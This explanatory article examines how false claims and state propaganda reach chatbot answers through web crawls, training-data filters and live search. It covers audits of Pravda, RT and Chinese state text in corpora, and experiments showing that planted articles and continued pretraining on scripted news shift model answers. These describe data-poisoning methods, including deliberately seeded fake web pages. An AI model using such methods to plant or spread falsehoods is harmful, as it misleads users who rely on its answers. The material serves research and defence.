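# How AI systems underestimate disinformation and repeat false claims from the web

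## How a false claim travels from the web to an AI answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. The web contains mistakes, rumours, satire, advertising and deliberate lies, so some false claims end up in chatbots' answers. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how the claims get there.

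### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent of those who spread them. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread to deceive. Propaganda is content that promotes a political side, and it may be true, false or slanted. For example, a government that publicises its enemy's real war crimes is spreading propaganda that is true.

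Other writers define these terms differently. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of experiments with AI-written fake news, uses "misinformation" only for false claims that people share without meaning to deceive. In *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) define disinformation as false content that someone shares to cause harm, and they call genuine information spread for the same purpose "mal-information".

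Under any of these definitions, the intent belongs to people. Someone who fabricates a story about a vaccine spreads disinformation. A chatbot that repeats the story a year later passes on the same false claim, but it isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, because its training rewarded it for matching human text. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems mislead people, also treats mimicking text as a different goal from modelling the world accurately. The survey still calls the behaviour deceptive because it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth. That fairly describes the effect on readers, but the cause matters more to anyone trying to fix the system, and it lies in the text the system learned from and how it was trained.

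### How developers build a model, and how it searches

Most of what a model can say about the world comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model is given passages from a huge body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next word more probable. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Nothing in it labels a sentence true or false, so the model learns to predict false sentences about lead poisoning in the same way as correct ones.

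Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and corrects errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they dislike. For mathematics and computer code, they can reward answers that a program has verified. Few claims about news, health or history can be checked this way.

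Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. According to Google, the model behind its AI search features generates several related queries at once, Google's ordinary ranking systems pick relevant pages, and the model writes an answer from those pages with links. ChatGPT works similarly. When it uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

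A false web page can therefore reach an answer through the trained model, or through a search made on the spot.

### One invented claim, two routes

Suppose a website publishes an article falsely claiming that the water company in Eastmere, an imaginary town, has been putting lithium in the tap water to keep residents calm.

To get into a model by training, the article must first enter a web crawl, a bulk copy of web pages that software gathers. The main public one is Common Crawl, run by a non-profit organisation. If its crawler visits the site, Common Crawl is unlikely to remove the article. The Mozilla Foundation explains that Common Crawl deliberately curates little, on the principle that raw data is more useful to the people who work with it. It even leaves in hate speech so that researchers can study it.

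The developer then filters the crawled text before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several aims for this filtering, which are to reduce harmful content, duplicates, and copyright and privacy violations, to remove dangerous knowledge, and to improve the spread of topics and sources. It does not list removing false claims. A calm, grammatical article with a false claim about tap water could pass all of these filters, though removing duplicates would reduce fifty identical copies to one.

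If the article survives, its effect in pretraining depends a good deal on how many other texts repeat its claim. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, gives the usual rule that the more often a false fact occurs in the training text, the more likely the model is to reproduce it, so a single article may have little effect. During post-training, a human rater could mark down an answer about drugged water, but only if somebody thinks to ask about Eastmere. After that, the company's output filters could still block the claim, or the model might answer "I don't know".

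*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces an unintentional error, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", from scientific papers to AI models. The term seems to have arisen when two papers from the 1950s were digitised and the software joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later it appeared in Iranian papers, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The researchers gave AI models snippets of the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing public information about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. This is an inference, since OpenAI and many other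 developers do not publish precise details of their training data.

The search route is shorter. A resident asks a chatbot whether there is lithium in Eastmere's water, and the chatbot searches for something like "Eastmere water lithium". The search engine may not have indexed the article, or may rank the company's test results above it. But the article has an advantage because it uses the exact words of the query, and a water company that adds no lithium has no reason to publish a page denying that it does. Researchers call a topic like this, where a search finds little or no reliable coverage, a data void. The model could still warn in its answer that the article is doubtful, because it comes from an unknown site, gives no laboratory figures and is not backed by a second report. The last safeguard is the user, who can open the link. OpenAI advises users to do this and warns that results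 and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried this himself and described the result in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. He posted an article on his little-visited personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take first place with her own article, but failed. Germain guesses that this was because several pages already carried his version, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to say it was untrue.

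The hot-dog claim also shows how quickly a company can stop a single claim from spreading this way. Gizmodo reported that after the publicity, Google's AI answer no longer named any prominent hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and ChatGPT had apparently dropped Germain's title too. The microscopy phrase has been much harder to remove. Filtering the training text for it would also delete the articles that expose it.

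It can be hard to tell from outside whether a chatbot picked up a false claim in training or through a web search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and in preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. The preprints stated that their contents were made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Several chatbots still came to suggest the condition, though only after likelier ones such as allergies. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl and training. But she also says that the posts were picked up immediately and that the models take in live information from the internet, which fits a web search at least as well, so her account doesn't settle which route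 the claim took. She adds that a peer-reviewed article cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave later models and searches a more credible-looking source for it.

### Imitative falsehoods and hallucinations

When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. This is false, but many people believe it and have written it down. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such answers "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They designed *TruthfulQA*, a set of test questions, to draw out these answers.

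A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up rather than takes from a source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Presumably no web page gives any of those dates as his birthday. The model had learned the format of a birthday and generated dates that fit it.

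Bad data cannot be the whole explanation for this, because Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. The proof turns the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Draw a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If this judge is wrong on a share m of the test, then the share e of false statements among the model's own outputs satisfies

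e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. The paper argues that pretraining makes δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. What remains is m, and m is large for facts with no pattern behind them. Nothing about a person lets anyone work out a birthday that the text does not contain. One consequence is easy to state: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

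Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore want the scoring of the main tests changed.

Training a model to hold back when its probabilities are spread across many answers would not do much to correct the false claim about knuckles, because the training text keeps giving the same false answer. Correcting such a claim requires changing the data or teaching the model the correct answer afterwards. *Right, No Matter Why* took the strict view that feedback in later training only reduces imitative falsehoods, and that only training on curated data eliminates them permanently. Cleaner data, however, would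 not have helped DeepSeek-V3 give a birthday that was missing from its training data.

The meaning of "hallucination" is not settled either, so two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may be counting different things. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts imitative falsehoods as hallucinations and gives the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb as an example. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts them. Neither term fits Germain's hot-dog title well. The chatbots took it from one bad page, so they did not make it up, but hardly anyone had written it, so it was not a common belief.

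### Three ways to underestimate disinformation

Underestimating disinformation means missing a false claim or an unreliable source, or trusting it more than the evidence supports. Developers do this when they fail to notice false text in their training data. Such text is hard to catch because Common Crawl, a web archive used to train many models, contains millions of gigabytes, and developers can't write a filter for a nonsense phrase until they know it exists.

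An AI answer gives a false claim too much credence when it states the claim too firmly or relies on a poor source, as Google's and ChatGPT's answers did with Germain's website. "Credence" here describes the answer, whether or not the model believes anything.

The people who measure the problem can also get it wrong. An audit puts a fixed set of questions to AI systems and grades the answers, so it can catch only what its questions cover. If an auditor picks claims that newspapers have already debunked, a chatbot with web search will find the debunkings and do well, and the auditor will learn little about Eastmere from its score. Software that detects false claims has the same trouble with claims unlike those its makers had in mind.

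Counts of repeated false claims can also be too high. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. A month later Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim. They object, among other things, that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own sample is small, and they call it preliminary. Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user meets such a claim, because both tests deliberately asked about Kremlin falsehoods.

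### Who decides that a claim is false

Every such count depends on someone's judgment of what is false, and many researchers rely on professional fact-checkers for that judgment. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* uses false stories on five topics, including COVID-19 and the Russo-Ukrainian war, taken from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and that of the news agency AFP. This works for claims that have spread widely enough for fact-checkers to examine them, but five of the 13 questions that Alyukov and colleagues used concerned details too obscure for anyone to have publicly debunked.

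Official records, such as election returns, court files and laboratory results, settle many other claims. In Eastmere, however, the accused company would supply the record, so a careful researcher would also want figures from an outside laboratory. Careful people also disagree about the answers. When Lin and colleagues had two outsiders check samples of their questions, the outsiders disagreed with the reference answers in 6 to 7% of cases. The team suspected this was partly because they had rushed.

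A researcher with a million web pages cannot check each one, so they often rely on ratings of whole outlets. NewsGuard sells such ratings, which score a site on practices like correcting its errors and disclosing its owners. These ratings can mislabel individual articles, since a disreputable site can report a football score correctly and a good newspaper can print a mistake. Some American conservatives also accuse NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets, which the company denies.

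## State propaganda and false text in training data

To keep false text out of a training corpus, a developer has to judge what is false across billions of pages. Most filters instead check a page's address, language, punctuation and resemblance to writing the developer already trusts. State media tend to do well on these checks because governments pay for large amounts of clean, edited text and publish it for free.

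### How a web crawl becomes a training corpus

Common Crawl releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages about once a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The crawler saves the HTML that a web server sends but does not run the scripts that many modern sites use to load their text. Site owners can ask crawlers to keep out, or help them by publishing a sitemap, which lists the site's pages.

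Software then extracts the readable text and discards menus and other clutter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text survives this step and later ones. They simulated the process behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus, on web pages with readers' comments. Extraction kept 72% of the comments they tested. Of the pages, 29% then passed rules about length, symbols and repetition, 40% of those passed a test for English, and 47% of the remainder passed a quality score. About one page in 18 passed all three filters. Test comments the team had inserted survived about as often as ordinary ones.

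Most of the rules concern a page's form. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) gives exact thresholds for a model built by the Latvian company Tilde for 34 European languages. The filter discards a page if it has fewer than 50 words, if capitals make up more than 23% of its characters or digits more than 11%, or if fewer than 8% of its words are very common ones such as "the". Punctuation must make up between 1.2% and 8% of the characters. The invented article about lithium in Eastmere's water would pass, and so would a correction of it, because changing a few words hardly affects the ratios.

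Software that removes duplicates compares only wording, so a reworded false claim gets through. Tilde's software, for example, deletes repeated lines, and then paragraphs in which more than half of the five-word sequences have already appeared. Some developers also remove duplicates only within each monthly crawl, including the developers of FineWeb, a large open corpus made from Common Crawl. An article that stays online for a year can therefore enter the corpus several times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million.

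The quality score usually comes from a classifier, a small program that learns to tell good examples from bad ones. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of how such filters treat African American English, rebuilt the classifier that Google used for its PaLM model. The classifier's good examples came from Wikipedia, books and a collection of linked web pages, and its bad examples were Common Crawl pages. Nobody labelled anything true or false, so the score measures how closely a page resembles an encyclopaedia, a book or a page that people link to. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) notes that there is no universal standard for "high-quality" data. It counts news articles, blogs and recipes as good text, and menus, copyright notices and programming code as bad. A fabricated news story has the form of a news story, so it counts as good text. The same method can throw out honest writing that looks unusual.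 According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters often exclude whole communities and subjects.

Using a blocklist, a list of web addresses to leave out, is the one common step that can take a source's reliability into account. Tilde blocked domains that European authorities had banned for spreading propaganda and falsehoods, including those on the Latvian media regulator's list. Its researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the total. This presumably also removed a good deal of accurate history and reporting.

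Tilde's blocklists probably fell short because propaganda also appears on mainstream sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked pages, since many were on mainstream sites. The study tested search results rather than a training corpus, but a blocklist would have the same weakness in both.

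### What developers disclose

Tilde is unusual in publishing its thresholds. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports what four better-known developers say about their training data. OpenAI names broad categories: public internet data, material from other companies, and information from users and human trainers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Chinese text from Common Crawl, with duplicates removed. Elon Musk's company xAI adds posts from the social network X. Mistral, a French developer, declines to comment on its data.

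An outsider could not learn from any of this whether a particular propaganda site was in the corpus, or what a filter did with it. Researchers therefore have to search public corpora that resemble the secret ones, or test finished models for traces of particular texts.

### Pravda, RT and Glassbridge in Common Crawl

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the English-language site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network and found 37 articles as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site has a detailed sitemap that helps crawlers find its pages, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had also come to treat the site as more valuable.

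It is unknown whether any model has learned from those pages. DFRLab wanted a large model with public weights that had not been through post-training, because the training that turns a model into an assistant hides much of the text it would otherwise reproduce. Few such models exist. The training data for the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

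So DFRLab tried older material, giving Llama the opening of a known article and letting it continue. One article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, promoted a false Kremlin story about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce such a long passage by chance, so the text was almost certainly in its training data. However, the copy could have come from another website or from a collection other than Common Crawl. The test also doesn't show that a chatbot would tell users the laboratories exist, because the raw model was only continuing an article.

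DFRLab ran the same test on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site "Reliable Russian News" during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab takes this as evidence that a page in Common Crawl is not necessarily in a model's training data. That is correct, since Meta filters and scores pages before training, but the test result is weak evidence for it. Models can reproduce only a little of their training data, about 1% by one estimate for a model called GPT-J. Doppelgänger's articles may therefore have been in Llama's training data without this test detecting them.

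Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, mostly failed at an earlier stage, when Common Crawl copied its websites. The sites load their articles with scripts, so Common Crawl's software saved the pages without the article text. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any of them. The sites' design kept the articles out without anyone at Meta or Common Crawl having to judge them. The network's press releases do not depend on scripts, and Llama reproduced one almost exactly, an announcement of a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War.

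DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The RT result supports the first statement for one model and a few texts. The second is a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on how many of the 40,000 pages survive filtering and how many documents it takes to change a model, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

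### Chinese state text in an open corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough study of state media in training data. It combines six studies, five of them about China. The researchers call news that the Chinese state scripts or selects "state-coordinated media". Their collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

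In their first study, the researchers looked for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scored the similarity of two documents' sequences from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two research assistants read pairs that scored just above 0.2. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

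By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article. Only 12% came from a known government or news website, so a blocklist of such sites would miss the other 88%. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues' main explanation is that official phrases spread across the Chinese internet as other people copy them.

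The paper also reports about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it counts state media by shared text and Wikipedia by web address. When the team matched Wikipedia by shared text too, the ratio fell to about 12.

Since companies keep their training data secret, the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the official wording. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced a close match to the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

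Many of the state phrases are political formulas, such as a list of doctrines from Deng Xiaoping Theory to Xi Jinping Thought. A model could have learned such a formula from the machine manufacturer's website without training on any state newspaper. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages, chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. Models could recite some of these too, which is better evidence that whole articles were in the training data.

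### Why 0.002% and 1.64% are hard to compare

Dividing DFRLab's 40,000 Pravda pages by the 2 billion pages in one crawl gives 0.002%. The Chinese figure of 1.64% is about 800 times as high, but the two studies counted different things and divided them by different totals, so the ratio does not measure the relative success of the two propaganda efforts.

DFRLab counted pages from a single site across the whole archive, so their share of any one crawl must be below 0.002%. Its total also includes pages in every language. About 46% of Common Crawl's documents are in English, according to *Do language models favor their home countries?*, so the upper limit would be about 0.004% if only English pages were included in the total. Waight and colleagues counted any document, on any site, that shared enough text with a national media system, and divided by the number of documents in one language left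 after filtering.

Estimates of state media in training data also depend on how researchers identify it. Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, using a list of state outlets, and found that they make up only 0.2% of Chinese text in FineWeb-2. This is compatible with the higher figure for CulturaX. If only 12% of the matches in CulturaX were on government or news sites, those pages made up about 0.2% of its Chinese documents. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since the teams used different corpora and lists, but the comparison shows that a count by address can leave out the many matches on other sites.

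| What the researchers counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda pages in the whole archive (DFRLab) | All pages in one crawl | 0.002% |
| Documents sharing text with Chinese state-coordinated media (Waight and colleagues) | Chinese documents in CulturaX | 1.64% |
| The same, for documents naming certain leaders or institutions | Chinese documents with the same keyword | 3–24% |
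| Pages from state media sites (Li and colleagues) | Chinese pages in FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| The same | Russian pages in FineWeb-2 | 1.0% |
| The same | Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2 | 7.8% |
| The same | Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 | 17.8% |

The share of state propaganda among documents that mention a Chinese leader is probably more useful than any overall percentage for predicting what a chatbot will say about that leader. DFRLab doesn't give this share for the subjects that Pravda covers.

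### Why smaller languages are more exposed

The same number of state media pages makes up a much larger share of the training data in a language with little text online. Forty thousand pages would be 2% of the data for a language with 2 million pages in the corpus, and there would be less other writing to contradict them. Russian state outlets publish far more than Belarusian ones, but state media make up only 1.0% of the Russian portion of FineWeb-2 because the Russian-language web is so large.

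These shares measure state ownership and influence, and much of the text may be accurate. State media supply 7.7% of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk, all of it from editorially independent outlets. In Uyghur, government-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the state media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur text. Li and colleagues use labels from 2025, which class the United States agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as government-controlled, so some of the controlled pages in Uyghur may not come from Chinese outlets.

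Independent outlets are also leaving the crawls. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest change came in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers starting to block crawlers. The effect on English as a whole is small, because all state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. A language that gets much of its text from a few broadcasters could lose far more if the independent ones left the crawls.

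Some methods that help AI models with small languages also repeat any errors in the training text. Tilde had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian and 397 billion of English, so it used the Latvian text about 2.35 times to improve the balance. A false article that passed the Latvian filters would have been repeated too.

### Whether state text changes a model's answers

Of the six studies in the *Nature* paper, only the third changes the training text and measures the result. The team continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents. The first set contained news scripted by the Chinese government, the second contained other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text without the matching documents. The team then gave every version the same English-language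 training to act as an assistant.

The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than those of a version without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, this would happen about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it happened almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

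This is causal evidence that scripted news can change a model, and that it does so more than other Chinese news about similar events. It does not show how much the news changed ChatGPT or Claude. The Llama model was trained on the new articles last, and later text tends to have more influence. Its earlier training data also contained so little Chinese that there was not much to dilute the articles' effect. All three sets of documents, including the ordinary web text, made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect may come from training on Chinese writing in general. However, that writing comes from a censored internet, so it also reflects state influence.

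The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share its characters. Answers in traditional Chinese changed most, followed by those in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. English answers changed too. If commercial models learn in a similar way, their answers about the Chinese government should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in different languages

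In the fourth and fifth studies, the researchers looked for that difference by putting the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English, then translating the answers so that judges could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one originally in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

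The same pattern appeared in four commercial models when a language model judged their answers. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese in 88.2% of comparisons, and the smaller Claude Sonnet did so in 68.8%. The figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, so the more capable model in each family showed the larger gap. The fifth study repeated the test with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results.

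These tests changed only the language of the question, so they show that asking in Chinese causes a more favourable answer, but they can't show why. State media in the training data would produce such a gap, and so might the opinions of ordinary Chinese writers, the removal of criticism by censors, or post-training that works better in English.

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. For each country, the team put about 134 questions on its politics to the models in English and in the local language, then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the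 answers either differed little between languages or tended to be more critical in the local one.

That result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. But the trend did not appear when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive about everything in, say, Vietnamese. The trend also mostly held when they compared answers with those in Spanish or Chinese instead of English. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and argue that state control of the media best explains the six studies' results taken together. The argument is reasonable, but only the Llama experiment tested its central step directly.

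### The tests on newer models

The main audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated three of the studies on models from 2025 and 2026. Its *Memorization Evidence* page covers ten of the newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models completed more of the state phrases than the older ones had.

The size of that increase is uncertain because the test changed. The newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The researchers also began searching the whole answer for a match, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary web text is still fair within each model, though, and the models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary text.

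The *Cross-National Audit* page reports the same pattern in the comparison of countries. This time the researchers left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results rest on a more selective set. All the newer models were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

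### Favourable answers and false answers

None of these percentages measures how often answers were false. The judges in the *Nature* paper decided which answer reflected better on a government, and that answer can be entirely true, for example if it describes new railways and leaves out political prisoners. Slanted wording makes it harder to separate false answers from favorable ones. In the articles that Li and colleagues collected, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A model that writes "rejoined" implies that the transfer was legitimate, though it may still get the dates and events right.

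*Do language models favor their home countries?* offers some evidence that a favourable tone and false answers go together. Researchers asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to rate six world leaders, and tested the OpenAI and DeepSeek models in both English and Chinese. Ratings of Xi Jinping and China were higher in Chinese. When these models rated a leader higher, they also tended to agree more with false claims that flattered that leader.

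The link was weaker for false claims that attacked a leader. OpenAI's model agreed with far fewer of those, and DeepSeek's model censored those about Xi and Emmanuel Macron. The audit suggests that safeguards against abusive content block hostile falsehoods but not flattering ones. It also cites earlier audits that counted false claims directly, in which ChatGPT gave more disinformation in Chinese than in English.

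## What training does when the web contradicts itself

A training corpus can contain both RT's false story about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories and articles that refute it. Which version the trained model repeats depends largely on how often each one appears and whether the false accounts agree with one another.

### The training objective

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the cross-entropy loss. For a passage of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, the loss is

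L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss when p is 1 and a lot when p is close to 0.

The loss formula does not depend on whether the passage is true. Suppose 70% of the documents that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, its average loss on that word is about 0.61, using natural logarithms. If it gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01, its average loss rises to about 1.39, even though it is almost always right. Training therefore pushes the model towards the 70–30 split. If most documents said Sydney, training would push the model to give Sydney the higher probability.

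The split can vary with context, since the model predicts each token from the text before it. Canberra might get a probability of 0.99 in the middle of an encyclopaedia article and much less in a forum post full of other mistakes.

### Why scattered errors lose to the truth

Models often favor true answers even when the web contradicts itself. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) attributes part of this to simple arithmetic. Suppose half the documents that answer a question are right, and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so the right answer is ten times as likely as any one wrong answer. A chatbot that always gave its most probable answer would then always be right, but one that drew answers at random according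 to their probabilities would still be wrong half the time.

If every wrong document makes the same mistake, N is 1 and the odds are even. Once the false version is slightly more common than the true one, a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will give the false one every time. People who misremember a date tend to get it wrong in different ways, but everyone who thinks that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis makes the same mistake, and newspapers that print the same government script all repeat its false claims.

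The arithmetic also affects how researchers should measure a preference for truth. A common test compares the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong one. A model that copies frequencies passes this test whenever N is 2 or more, even though it has no preference for truth.

### Experiments with contradictory mathematics

To remove this advantage, Krestnikov compared the right answer with all the wrong ones together:

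share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(falseᵢ))

The main training corpus contained 5,000 math problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. A model that copied the frequencies in the corpus would score 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors could take. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, which Krestnikov calls a coherent error.

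When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. The usual method, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong answer, made the model's preference for the correct one look three to four times as large. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, partly because they also assigned probability to wrong answers that had never appeared in training. On a second mathematical corpus, a preference appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

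When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, models of every size preferred the correct solution in less than half of comparisons, with shares from 43.5% to 48.8%. About half of the shortfall below 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct answer, 86 million parameters | Same, 418 million to 3.08 billion |
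|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied, but predictable from the problem | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

The bottom row comes from a test in which the wrong answers varied, but one digit in the problem determined which error appeared. A model could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share then fell below half. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so it would be too strong to say that these models preferred the falsehood. The correct answer's overall share was lower because the model also put probability on other wrong answers, which may mean only that it was less sure of the arithmetic.

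The balance of documents strongly affected the model when the errors were coherent. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors had to be far more numerous to do comparable damage. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, although it made up only 20% of the text.

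Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing every "France" in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Each paragraph has one false version, so the simple comparison is fair.

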